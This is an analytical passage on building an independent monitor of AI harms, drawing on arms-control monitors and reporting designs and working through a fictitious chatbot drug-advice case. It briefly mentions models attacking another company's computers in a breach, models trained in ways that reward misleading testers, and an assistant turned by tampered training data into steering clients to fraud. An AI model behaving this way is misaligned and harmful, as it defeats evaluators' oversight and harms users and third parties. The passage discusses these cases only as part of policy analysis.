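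The best-documented case of a harm reaching legislators began at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. In October 2023 the school learned that fake nude images of female students had been circulating. Parents wrote to one another, organised meetings and pressed the school to respond. The police opened an investigation but had recovered no images. A 14-year-old student started a charity for victims and went with her mother to meet lawmakers in Washington. New Jersey then committed to drafting a law against such images, and two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, reintroduced a federal bill.

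The AIID has 21 tagged responses to this incident, enough for a reader to follow how the pressure grew. But the families and journalists created the campaign that the database recorded. Richards and colleagues give no indication that the lawmakers learned about the images from the AIID or relied on it.

### Citation and influence

People who study or regulate AI use the databases. The OECD used them for its reporting framework, according to McGregor, and researchers used them for the study of company filings. Students in an undergraduate machine-learning course that used the AIID as teaching material came to understand AI harms better and feel more urgency about them, according to research cited by Richards and colleagues.

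These uses could eventually change what companies do, for instance if a government writes the OECD's definition of an incident into law, but they are not themselves changes in company conduct. Information mostly passes from the press to the databases, so extensive coverage of an incident does not show that its database entry had any effect.

A government may praise a monitor's work without changing its own conduct. In July 1999, Myanmar's ambassador to the United States called the Landmine Monitor report "impressive both in its scope and coverage", but Myanmar's army has continued to use mines since then. Australia called the Monitor the most comprehensive and reliable source on landmines, but it did not change the legislation on joint operations that the ICBL had objected to.

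An AI database would have evidence comparable to Turkmenistan's if a company had announced a policy, faced criticism based on an entry, and then reversed the policy. The evidence would be stronger if competitors that had not faced the criticism kept similar policies. Editors could collect such evidence by recording what a company said before an entry appeared, when they told the company about the entry, and what it did next.

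### Where AI findings could be taken up

At a treaty meeting, the governments under review are present, other governments can question them, and everyone knows the subject will come up again next year. No single forum offers all of this for AI companies.

Legislative hearings are probably the closest substitute for public questioning. California's legislators asked officials at a hearing in August 2026 whether the state's law covered the Hugging Face breach, and they could hold another hearing after the state publishes its first yearly summary of incidents in 2027. A monitor could release its findings in time for that hearing, much as the ICBL does for the states parties. However, hearings depend on legislators' interest, and legislators may move on to another subject the following year.

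Regulators have more power, and Allmendinger and colleagues list several regulators that could make a harm expensive for the company responsible. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission can fine very large online platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The EU AI Act sets a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. Competition authorities could act when AI concentrates too much power in one company, a type of harm that companies hardly ever disclose to investors. But each regulator can act only within its own rules, and much of its work on a case may be confidential.

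Investors already receive company reports regularly and could ask why one omitted a serious incident. They would mostly ask about incidents that might cost them money. Their questions would also leave out most of the incidents in the study, because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the SEC.

The OECD has its own incident monitor, so a private monitor could present findings there without first explaining what an incident is. But the OECD's members are states, so the companies would not have to answer. Government AI safety institutes could test whether a reported fault remains in a newer model, but they cannot impose fines.

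The questions that other governments put to Ecuador would be hard to reproduce in any of these forums. States parties have all given up the same weapon and have an interest in making sure the others do too. AI companies have less reason to question a competitor's safety record in public, since the competitor could do the same to them.

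## What other weapons monitors show

Landmine Monitor had advantages that had little to do with its methods. Mines injure people visibly, most armies can manage without them, and a large majority of governments had promised to give them up. Patricia Lewis, then director of UNIDIR, cautioned in her introduction to the volume by Borrie and Martin Randin that the lessons of recent negotiations on mines, explosive remnants of war and small arms were not obvious. She called each negotiation "functionally unique".

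The same doubt applies to monitoring. Private groups have also monitored weapons that governments keep secret, weapons that armies value highly, and fighters who cannot join the Mine Ban Treaty. Each case differs from mines in several ways at once, so none can isolate the effect of a single difference, but together they show which of the Monitor's advantages were hardest to do without.

### Stations around a nuclear test site

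In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said they were keeping to the limit in the meantime. During the 1980s American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. NRDC wanted to show that governments could check compliance with a test ban. Its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the cost of the first year at $2.4 million, more than Landmine Monitor received for its 2004 report, which covered the whole world. That July, American scientists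 installed about a dozen instruments near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). NRDC planned to put more sensitive instruments in holes 300 feet deep, where it expected them to detect explosions of only a few tons.

Nobody needed these stations to learn that a 150-kiloton explosion had taken place, because its waves reach instruments all over the world. The argument was about its size. Seismologists average the measurements from many stations into a magnitude, M, and use it to work out the yield in kilotons, q:

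M = A + B log q + bias correction

A and B come from past explosions of known yield, and the correction allows for the rock under the test site. The hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger from a distance than an equally powerful American one. When the Americans set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

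In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific panel accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the yields. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) blame this decision for the charges that the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton test limit. With the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain.

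The random error was large. With a single method, 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, an uncertainty factor of two. Combining independent methods reduces it. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor F is:

F = K^(1/√Z)

Combining two methods that are each accurate to a factor of two gives an estimate accurate to a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives one accurate to a factor of 1.5. Stations inside the Soviet Union made it easier to combine methods because they could record types of wave that fade over long distances.

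The Soviet government let Americans work near its main test site but kept control of what they recorded. It had stopped testing in August 1985, so the new stations had no Soviet weapons tests to measure. In February 1987, shortly before it resumed testing, it ordered the American team to switch off its equipment for at least three days, according to NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. A monitor is poor protection against cheating if the host can have it switched off. The scientists could still learn how seismic waves travelled through the local rock, and in September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions for that purpose.

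The American government was less welcoming. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the planned sites around the Nevada test area only if they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method for measuring yields. In CORRTEX, the shock wave crushes a cable placed in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. Someone has to install the cable beforehand, so the method is useless against a secret test. The Soviets declined, and NRDC chose the sites without their seismologists. By October 1987, instruments in the American desert were sending data directly to a laboratory in San Diego, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*.

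### What the seismologists changed

NRDC said its project helped bring about an August 1986 vote in the House of Representatives to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. It wrote that some moderate members had taken the agreement as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn. NRDC was describing its own achievement, and members had other reasons to vote for a pause, including the fact that the Soviet Union had already paused its own tests.

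These stations had a clearer effect on later monitoring. In July 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, although one of its officials was complaining that seismologists had "no hard data" from the country. In April 1988, the Geological Survey and a consortium of American universities made their own agreement with the Soviet Academy, and government money replaced NRDC's.

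Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, lists the three stations that the treaty's new verification rules assigned to the United States for measuring Soviet tests. Two of them, at Arti and Obninsk, had begun under a second agreement between NRDC and the Academy. NRDC stopped running stations because governments had taken over the work.

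The charge of cheating also faded. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, and the administration's February 1990 report no longer called violations "likely". *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, treats these events as an example of scientists and NGOs achieving something that politicians could not. Cochran had conceived the project and Paine worked for NRDC, so their accounts are not neutral either. The technology office's conclusion is the strongest evidence because the office had no stake in NRDC's reputation, but it relied on much more than NRDC's stations.

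Better measurements let NRDC answer a technical objection to a test ban, but they did not bring about a ban during the Reagan years. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration wanted to keep testing and used doubts about verification as a pretext. They quote Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988, just after leaving a senior Pentagon post, that the more time people spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for a complete ban.

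An American test in Nevada the same year showed how easily a measurement can lead to a false accusation. Soviet scientists were there to observe CORRTEX, which reportedly measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. American officials insisted that the test had been within the limit, and the Soviet news agency agreed, reporting that Soviet instruments had measured 140 kilotons. The CORRTEX reading was within the method's normal error, but the Americans had been slower to make the same allowance for Soviet tests.

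### A copy of the Monitor for biological weapons

Developing a biological weapon produces no seismic waves for monitors to detect. Laboratory staff may use the same equipment and microbes as vaccine makers, and often only their purpose makes the work illegal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no formal verification system, as NTI explains. Governments are only encouraged to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme although it was one of the convention's three official keepers.

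In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added checks, and the negotiations collapsed. Nine NGOs responded by launching the BioWeapons Prevention Project in November 2002. BioWeapons Prevention Project (2004) names the campaign against landmines as an inspiration. The project had 32 member organisations by 2004, and it began its outreach in South Africa, where hearings had already exposed the apartheid government's chemical and biological programme. Even there, NGOs told the organisers to begin by explaining what biological weapons were and why people in developing countries should care, which landmine campaigners seldom had to do in villages with minefields.

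In December 2010 the BioWeapons Prevention Project published the first *BioWeapons Monitor*, which took *Landmine Monitor* as its "role model". Researchers used open sources and questioned officials to write a chapter on each country, and governments could comment before publication. The 2012 edition covered eight countries, according to SSPC, an Indian research group that took part. *BioWeapons Monitor 2014* covered nineteen of the Biological Weapons Convention's 170 members, chosen partly because they led their regions in biotechnology.

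The researchers found no evidence that any of the nineteen countries had broken the convention. This is weak reassurance, because they mainly recorded what each country was able to do. They listed vaccine factories, national laws, unusual disease outbreaks and laboratories with the highest containment level, which scientists need for viruses such as Ebola. A government could have a secret weapons programme, and the chapter on its country could still be unremarkable. Goose and Wareham's colleagues, by contrast, could look for mine victims even where a government denied laying mines.

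Even the laboratories were hard to count. The editors counted 34 in operation across twelve countries. Those numbers match only if China is included among the twelve countries but its laboratory, which was not yet working, is left out of the 34. The total also includes two laboratories in Japan that were running at a lower level of containment.

Official reports were little help. Sixteen of the nineteen governments had submitted their yearly confidence-building forms by November 2014, but only six had made them public. Rappert (2011), in *A Step Backward for the Prohibition of Bioweapons*, contrasts the openness of the mine and cluster munition treaties with an older tradition of a few officials handling arms control in private. The biological weapons researchers were trying the open approach with governments that mostly still followed the older one.

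They also lacked local researchers in some of the most important countries. Two people at an organisation in Virginia wrote the chapters on China, Russia, South Korea and Australia, as well as the United States. An employee of the Czech State Office for Nuclear Safety wrote the Czech chapter. Her facts may have been accurate, but the chapter did not give readers an outsider's view of the Czech government.

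The 2014 volume was the fifth and appears to have been the last in that form. A lack of money is the most likely reason. In its first two years the project had grants from five governments, two private foundations and a Swedish-based commission. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor* acknowledges that Norway alone paid for its third edition, and only Norway and Switzerland paid for the fifth. It is also harder to raise money for a series that finds no violations and has no victims to show than for one about mines.

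The project has shrunk but still exists. The BioWeapons Prevention Project announces an online "Monitor 2.0" on its home page and still publishes reports on the convention's meetings, such as *The BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026). One man writes these reports and takes sole responsibility for their contents. They help outsiders follow the diplomacy but don't replace the work of researchers asking questions in nineteen countries.

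### Armies that dispute the count

Bombs and shells injure people as visibly as mines do, but armies depend on them much more. Governments have endorsed a political declaration about using them in populated areas, but no treaty bans them. A private monitor therefore has a lot of harm to record, much of it during fighting its staff cannot reach.

The Explosive Weapons Monitor combines data from ACLED, which records political violence around the world, and Insecurity Insight, which records attacks on services such as hospitals and schools. Its *Methodology*, updated in June 2026, warns that most of Insecurity Insight's incidents have not been independently verified, and that nobody can be certain who was responsible for each attack. For some purposes, the Monitor publishes only a range of incidents for each army or group, such as 100 to 199.

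Injury counts are even less certain than death counts because reporters often leave injuries out. In the monitor's earlier monthly figures, injured people made up between 41% and 79% of civilian casualties, and its staff now use that range to estimate injuries from deaths. For 100 deaths, the staff estimate between about 69 injuries (100 × 41/59) and about 376 (100 × 79/21).

The formula gives readers a sense of scale, but it can get a trend wrong. If better ambulances saved people who would once have died, deaths would fall and injuries would rise, but the formula would show both falling. Landmine Monitor avoids this problem by counting injured people directly, though it misses many of them.

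Assigning responsibility is another difficulty. When ACLED attributes an attack to a coalition, the Explosive Weapons Monitor does not count it against any individual member. This is fair to a government whose aircraft may have been elsewhere, but a country that bombs as part of a coalition can then have fewer attacks recorded against it than one that bombs alone.

Airwars, a London-based non-profit founded in 2014, collects claims of civilian deaths from local news and social media, including many in Arabic, and grades them by the strength of their sources. During the war against Islamic State, it passed its findings to the US-led coalition, which named Airwars in its public reports as the source of many of the claims it assessed.

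The coalition has accepted that its strikes in Iraq and Syria killed about 1,400 civilians, while Airwars' lowest estimate is more than 8,000. The coalition relied heavily on its own strike records and video from the air, and it seldom interviewed survivors. Airwars had survivors' accounts but could not see the strike records, so each had good reason to doubt the other's figure. Still, the coalition spent years checking Airwars' claims, which suggests it saw some value in them, and some families received an official admission that they might not otherwise have had.

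### Following a serial number

Researchers can sometimes settle part of an argument about responsibility by examining the weapon. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, visit places where soldiers or police have captured arms. They photograph the serial numbers and factory marks, then ask the manufacturer or the exporting government who bought each item. They ask each successive buyer the same question until somebody cannot or will not answer.

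In 2017 the organisation published its findings on more than 40,000 items, mostly ammunition, recovered from Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. One anti-tank weapon, made in the European Union and sold to the United States, reached Islamic State fighters within two months of leaving the factory. A photograph of a number that matches an exporter's own sales records is much harder for the exporter to dispute than a journalist's interpretation of how the weapon got there.

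Tracing depends on cooperation from the people who sold the weapons, and a company with something to hide may not reply. Tracing also shows where a weapon went without proving that the first seller knew it would end up there. The Arms Trade Treaty Monitor, a project of the NGO coalition Control Arms, instead studies what governments report about their exports and imports. The treaty lets governments share their reports only with one another, so the Monitor's researchers cannot check a shipment that appears only in a confidential report. A serial number from the battlefield may then be the first public sign of the sale.

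### Promises from armed groups

Only states can join the Mine Ban Treaty, but rebels lay mines too. *Armed Non-State Actors and Landmines* (2006), by the Swiss NGO Geneva Call, cites data showing that each of the nineteen major armed conflicts in 2004 took place within one country's borders, so each involved at least one non-state armed group. Geneva Call began asking such groups to sign a "Deed of Commitment" soon after the treaty came into force. A group that signs gives up antipersonnel mines completely, promises to help with clearance and other work, and agrees to let Geneva Call check that it complies.

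By 2006, 31 groups had signed. Each gave a monitor a written promise and permission to visit, neither of which the treaty could provide. Rebels who laid mines also know where to find them, so their cooperation is valuable to clearance teams.

The number of signatures is weak evidence of how many mines the groups would otherwise have laid, because leaders who want international recognition, or who have little use for mines, are the most likely to sign. Geneva Call also has an interest in the deed's success, since it persuades the groups to sign and then reports on them. A Swiss ambassador wrote in his preface to the 2006 report that the deed had "decisively contributed" to better compliance, but his ministry had helped to pay for the research.

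Even so, the groups' signatures weaken the argument that a monitor needs a widely joined treaty. A promise by the monitored party can be enough to give outsiders something to check if it is specific and includes some form of access. The biological weapons researchers had a treaty with 170 members, but they had neither a specific promise to check nor any access.

### Where AI fits

AI companies and the people harmed each hold part of the evidence, as the coalition and the people it harmed did in Iraq and Syria. A user can describe what a chatbot told her, and the company has the record of the conversation. If a monitor sends the company a date, an account name and the exact words, the company will find it harder to say that it could not identify the conversation. It can still decide that it was not at fault, and outsiders will struggle to check that decision without the logs.

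Weapon tracing is harder for monitors of AI harms to imitate, because a fake video rarely carries a mark that survives copying and leads back to the person who made it. GovAI has proposed more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular AI agent. These would provide something closer to a serial number, but a monitor would still need the company to say whose number it was.

Geneva Call's approach would work better with companies than with anonymous fraudsters, who have no reason to sign anything. Large developers already publish rules for managing severe risks, but unlike Geneva Call's deeds, most of these rules give outsiders no right to check whether the company is following them.

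Anyone can test a public chatbot and measure how often it gives dangerous advice, much as a station in Norway could record a nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan. The results may still be misleading if the tester's questions differ from those of ordinary users, and only the company has the records needed to correct for this properly. Outsiders need the company's consent to see those records. OpenAI let METR's investigators in, and it could have ended their access as easily as the Soviet government had the seismometers switched off.

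Monitoring a model that a company uses only internally is more like monitoring a biological weapons programme. Outsiders may be able to count the company's data centres, as researchers counted high-containment laboratories, but they can learn from this only what the company could do and very little about what its models have done. Some AI harms, such as robotaxi crashes, are as public as mine injuries. For many others, the best evidence is inside a company, and its staff may be the only people who know that anything happened. The break-in at Hugging Face came to light partly because the models had attacked another company's computers and that company noticed.

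## What an independent monitor of AI harms would need

Without access to companies' records, an outside monitor needs people who will report what happened to them and staff who can check those reports. Researchers have recently published several designs for collecting such reports. The designs differ on who should report, how much to ask them, and whether the purpose is to prevent future failures or to hold someone responsible for past ones.

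### Four designs for reporting

New York's RAISE Act covers AI models according to the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this approach overlooks AI agents in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. A small firm can build an agent on a model that anyone may download, and the model's developer will never see what the agent does. They propose judging risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and collecting reports from all along the supply chain. They also want common standards for reports, cheaper ways to file them and strict rules on conflicts of interest.

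In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people report less candidly to somebody who can punish them. They suggest a separate system for each.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers flaws that outside researchers discover. Only three of the twelve existing reporting systems it examined accepted anonymous reports. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a separate form for each company. The FLARE-AI system produces one report and sends it to whichever companies, security agencies and databases the person chooses.

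*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth design, in which people affected by a single AI system submit reports about it and an operator looks for patterns. The operator could be the system's developer, a business customer or an outside organisation.

| Design | Purpose | Who reports | Who investigates | What the public sees | Protection for reporters |
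|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matias and Zhang | Notice failures early and prevent catastrophes | Companies along the supply chain | Not stated | Not stated; wants common standards | Not stated |
| Wei and Heim | Learning or accountability, in separate systems | Companies, employees, users, victims and others | Depends on the purpose; regulators where the aim is accountability | Depends on the purpose | Anonymity or confidentiality where reporters fear reprisals |
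| Longpre and colleagues | Get flaws to people who can fix them | Researchers and users | Whoever receives the report | Nothing, unless the reporter sends it to a public database | No name required; no stored copy by default |
| Dai and colleagues | Find patterns of harm in one system | Anyone the system affects | Whoever runs the scheme | Depends on who runs it | Depends on who runs it |

Investigation is the least developed part of these designs. Under FLARE-AI, a report may go to the company whose product failed. A private monitor that investigated cases itself would do work that governments mostly do now. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) counted 220 investigations of AI incidents led by regulators and other government bodies, 77 by media organisations and 72 by AI companies.

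### Many reports or thorough ones

Collecting reports from many kinds of people finds more harm. Even AI companies need human reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitoring, reported 38.3% of incidents. But a public web form is not enough. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. Even fewer would probably tell an unfamiliar NGO, so it would need shops, clinics and unions to pass on reports.

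An investigator needs details that most people who report harms do not have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the exact model version, the developer's instructions to the model, the tools it used and a log of everything it read and did. The forms that Longpre and colleagues examined had between 7 and 53 fields. A long form saves time for whoever checks the report, but discourages people from sending one. FLARE-AI sensibly requires only six fields and makes the rest optional, but somebody then has to follow up to get the missing facts.

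Dai and colleagues would look for patterns across many reports and rely less on the details of each one. Their model is VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. One report cannot show that a vaccine caused an illness, so officials look for problems that appear more often than expected. Analysis of these reports helped to establish that the extra risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was mainly in younger men. The American consumer finance bureau, by contrast, sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found some worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns.

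A general monitor could seldom find patterns across reports as VAERS does, because it would receive only a few reports about each of hundreds of products. It might find a pattern in reports about a very popular chatbot, but it would have to examine most other cases one at a time.

### Learning or accountability

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from incidents. NASA collects confidential reports from aviation workers and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use these reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. American railways copied the scheme, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim think AI companies might be just as reluctant, because they compete fiercely and already withhold technical information.

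Requiring companies to report to a regulator can work where they would not report voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite research finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% in American states that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not disclose breaches even when the thief had stolen the key.

A private monitor cannot compel reports or promise immunity from a regulator, so it has little reason to withhold companies' names from its findings. It can still protect an employee who sends it information by leaving out anything that would identify her.

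### An invented case

This example is fictitious. Ruth takes lithium for bipolar disorder. On 3 March she asks an online pharmacy's chat assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and it tells her she can. Ibuprofen can raise the amount of lithium in the blood to a dangerous level. On 14 March Ruth goes into hospital with lithium poisoning, from which she recovers. Her daughter reports the case to the monitor on 20 March.

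The intake form records what happened, when, which product was involved, who was harmed, whether that person agrees to the report, and how to get in touch. Ruth's daughter can mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. She cannot consent for her mother, so an editor phones Ruth. The editor then searches for similar reports and, because Ruth's injury was serious, chooses her case for a full examination.

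**Preservation.** Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default. If the pharmacy does the same, it will delete Ruth's conversation on 2 April, 13 days after her daughter's report. With Ruth's permission, the editor immediately writes to the pharmacy and the company that supplies its AI model, giving them the conversation's ID number and asking them to keep their records. The letter makes no accusation. Ruth exports her copy of the chat, and the editor stores it with a hash and a copy of the pharmacy's web page.

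The supplier may also update or retire the model without notice, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). To get a baseline for later tests, the editor asks Ruth's question in 20 new conversations that afternoon. The assistant gives the dangerous answer in six of them.

**Harm and the assistant's part.** Ruth sends her hospital letter and blood test result, and a pharmacist who advises the monitor confirms the lithium level was toxic. Dehydration or a higher lithium dose could also have caused this, but the hospital found neither. A receipt shows Ruth bought the ibuprofen six minutes after the assistant's answer. She did not read the packet's leaflet, which warned against taking ibuprofen with lithium. The editor grades each part of the claim separately, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend.

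| Question | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ruth have lithium poisoning? | Confirmed | Hospital letter and blood test |
| Did the assistant tell her ibuprofen was safe? | Strong | Exported chat, not yet compared with the company's log |
| Did its answer contribute to the poisoning? | Probable | Receipt; no sign of another cause; unread leaflet |
| Why did it give that answer? | Unknown | Only the companies have the records |

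On 10 April the editor sends these grades to both companies in a letter and requests a reply by 1 May. The editor asks whether the log matches Ruth's copy, which model version was running, whether other customers have complained and what the pharmacy has changed. The editor also asks whether the pharmacy has a written procedure for reproducing and verifying incidents, as Brennen recommends in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026).

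The pharmacy replies on 28 April and confirms the conversation. It says that the assistant normally checks a database of drug interactions, but that the connection failed from 1 to 5 March. It denies responsibility because the leaflet contained a warning. The model supplier replies that it has no record because it had agreed not to store the pharmacy's conversations.

The pharmacy's explanation is incomplete at best, because the assistant was still giving the dangerous answer on 20 March, two weeks after the connection was restored. The editor sends the pharmacy the test results and gives it another week to respond. The pharmacy then admits that the assistant sometimes answers without checking the database, and says it will require the assistant to check every time. Without the tests on the first day, the editor would probably have published the pharmacy's first explanation unchallenged.

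**Publication.** The entry names both companies but not Ruth. It gives the four grades, the test results and the companies' replies in full. The second grade is now "confirmed". The entry presents the explanation of the fault as the pharmacy's own, because nobody outside the pharmacy has inspected its system.

Six months later the editor asks the question 20 more times, and every answer is safe. If the assistant still failed 30% of the time, the chance of this would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand, so it has almost certainly improved. But its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The editor would need about 300 safe answers in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

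The editor also tries other dangerous combinations of drugs, in case the pharmacy has corrected only this one. The questions should resemble those of ordinary customers, because Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers.

Such checks are worthwhile because publicity often changes nothing. *What Comes After Harm?* describes an analytics system that the consultancy McKinsey supplied to the Rikers Island jail in New York. The system stayed in use after the news organisation ProPublica exposed its link to violence. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow, according to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024).

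### What checking costs

Suppose that a monitor receives 1,200 reports a year and examines a fifth of them fully, at an average of 15 hours each. That is 240 cases and 3,600 hours. If a full-time employee has 1,600 working hours a year for cases, the monitor needs 2.25 people. In general:

staff = reports × share examined × hours per case / 1,600

| Reports a year | Share examined | Hours per case | Total hours | Full-time staff |
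|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | One-fifth | 5 | 1,200 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | One-fifth | 15 | 3,600 | 2.25 |
| 1,200 | One-fifth | 40 | 9,600 | 6 |
| 1,200 | One-half | 15 | 9,000 | 5.6 |
| 2,400 | One-fifth | 15 | 7,200 | 4.5 |

The hours per case are the hardest figure to predict. An editor might confirm an invented legal citation in two hours by reading the court's ruling. Ruth's case, with its medical records, two rounds of letters and two sets of tests, could easily take 25 hours. An average of 15 hours could come from 180 simple cases at 8 hours each and 60 difficult ones at 36. The difficult quarter would take up 60% of the staff's time, so a few more difficult cases would soon create a backlog.

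The 2.25 people would also have no time to read the other 960 reports. Sorting all 1,200 at half an hour each would add 600 hours and bring the total to about 2.6 people. Language models could do some of this sorting and look for duplicates. The monitor would still have to pay for management, translation, fundraising and legal advice.

Editors should fully examine the reports that appear most serious, along with a random sample of the rest, so that they can estimate how many serious cases the first sorting missed. Suppose they choose 200 reports for their seriousness and 40 at random from the remaining 1,000. If four of the 40 turn out to be serious, the best estimate is that the first sorting missed about 100 serious cases, though the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 240.

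### Legal threats

A company could object to the monitor's tests or to what it publishes. The US Justice Department said in 2022 it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, CyberScoop reports. AI safety researchers lack comparable protection, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and some companies' terms of use restrict what they can test.

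In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, introduced a standard promise for companies. Those that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to relax some of their terms of service for it, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim against them. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. In Ruth's case, a promise from the pharmacy would not bind its model supplier.

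It might not protect the published entry either. In England, a company that sues for defamation has to show that a statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss, but even a weak claim is expensive to defend against. A monitor with three employees therefore needs insurance and a lawyer who reads the riskiest entries before publication. Separate grades also help, because "the assistant gave this answer" is much easier to defend than "the assistant poisoned a customer" when the second claim is only probable.

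Companies also have legal fears. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, argues that reporting can reduce them. A member of its staff told Bloomberg Government, in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, that a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. This is persuasive for a company that fixes the fault, but one that ignores the monitor's letter is worse off than before, because it can no longer claim that it did not know. Some lawyers will therefore advise a quick repair, and others saying as little as possible.

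A company may also offer the victim money for silence. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. The monitor should explain this risk to Ruth at the start, but should not press her to refuse a settlement she needs.

### Complainants' privacy

Ruth's file contains her diagnosis, her medicines and a private conversation. The monitor should ask for her permission separately to keep the file, to show parts of it to the company and to publish an account of it. The company needs the conversation's ID number to find the log, but it doesn't need her hospital letter unless it disputes the injury.

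Leaving out a woman's name may not be enough to keep her anonymous. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that people can recover sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Her age, town, illness and admission date might identify her to a neighbour or a local journalist. The entry could say "a customer with a long-term condition" and give only the month, although outsiders would then find it harder to check. The monitor could let an independent reviewer see the full file in confidence.

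Anonymous reporting protects people even better, but the editor cannot contact an anonymous person to ask for a receipt. The monitor could treat anonymous reports as leads and look for other evidence before publishing. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, but the monitor could not do the same because it needs the files to investigate. A court might order it to hand over those files, so it should delete what it no longer needs and not promise complete secrecy.

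Some evidence is illegal to possess, so the first question on the intake form should be whether the report involves sexual images of children, including artificial ones. FLARE-AI screens for this at its first stage and directs people with such reports to the proper authorities instead of accepting them. An editor who asked for a copy as proof could commit a crime and make the victim's situation worse.

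### When a company refuses access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how much an investigator's findings depend on access. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine the training data and trace the behaviour with high confidence to tampered examples. The firm has logs but not the model, so it reaches conclusions with medium confidence. An outside regulator sees only what the assistant told clients, and by then the provider has changed the model, so the regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why.

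A private monitor would usually be in the regulator's position but without its legal powers. If the pharmacy had ignored both letters, the editor could still have published the first three grades, with the cause marked "unknown". The entry should record what the editor asked for and when, and that the pharmacy did not answer. The editor should not treat silence as an admission, since a small company may have no one to deal with the letter. The monitor should also grade the seriousness of the harm separately from the certainty of the evidence. Otherwise a company could make an incident look less serious by withholding its records.

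Others may be able to get the evidence. In the EU and the UK, Ruth can demand a copy of the personal data the pharmacy holds about her, which could include the conversation. The pharmacy must normally respond within a month. If a hospital had bought the assistant, the monitor could ask the hospital for the logs even if the developer refused. A medicines regulator might investigate if the editor sent it several similar cases.

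For the most serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers let investigators work with the model on the company's premises or through a restricted technical connection. A monitor that accepts this access should publish the terms, including what the company may remove from the monitor's report. The two should also agree in advance that the monitor can disclose if the company withdraws access, because otherwise the company could end an inquiry as soon as investigators found something embarrassing.
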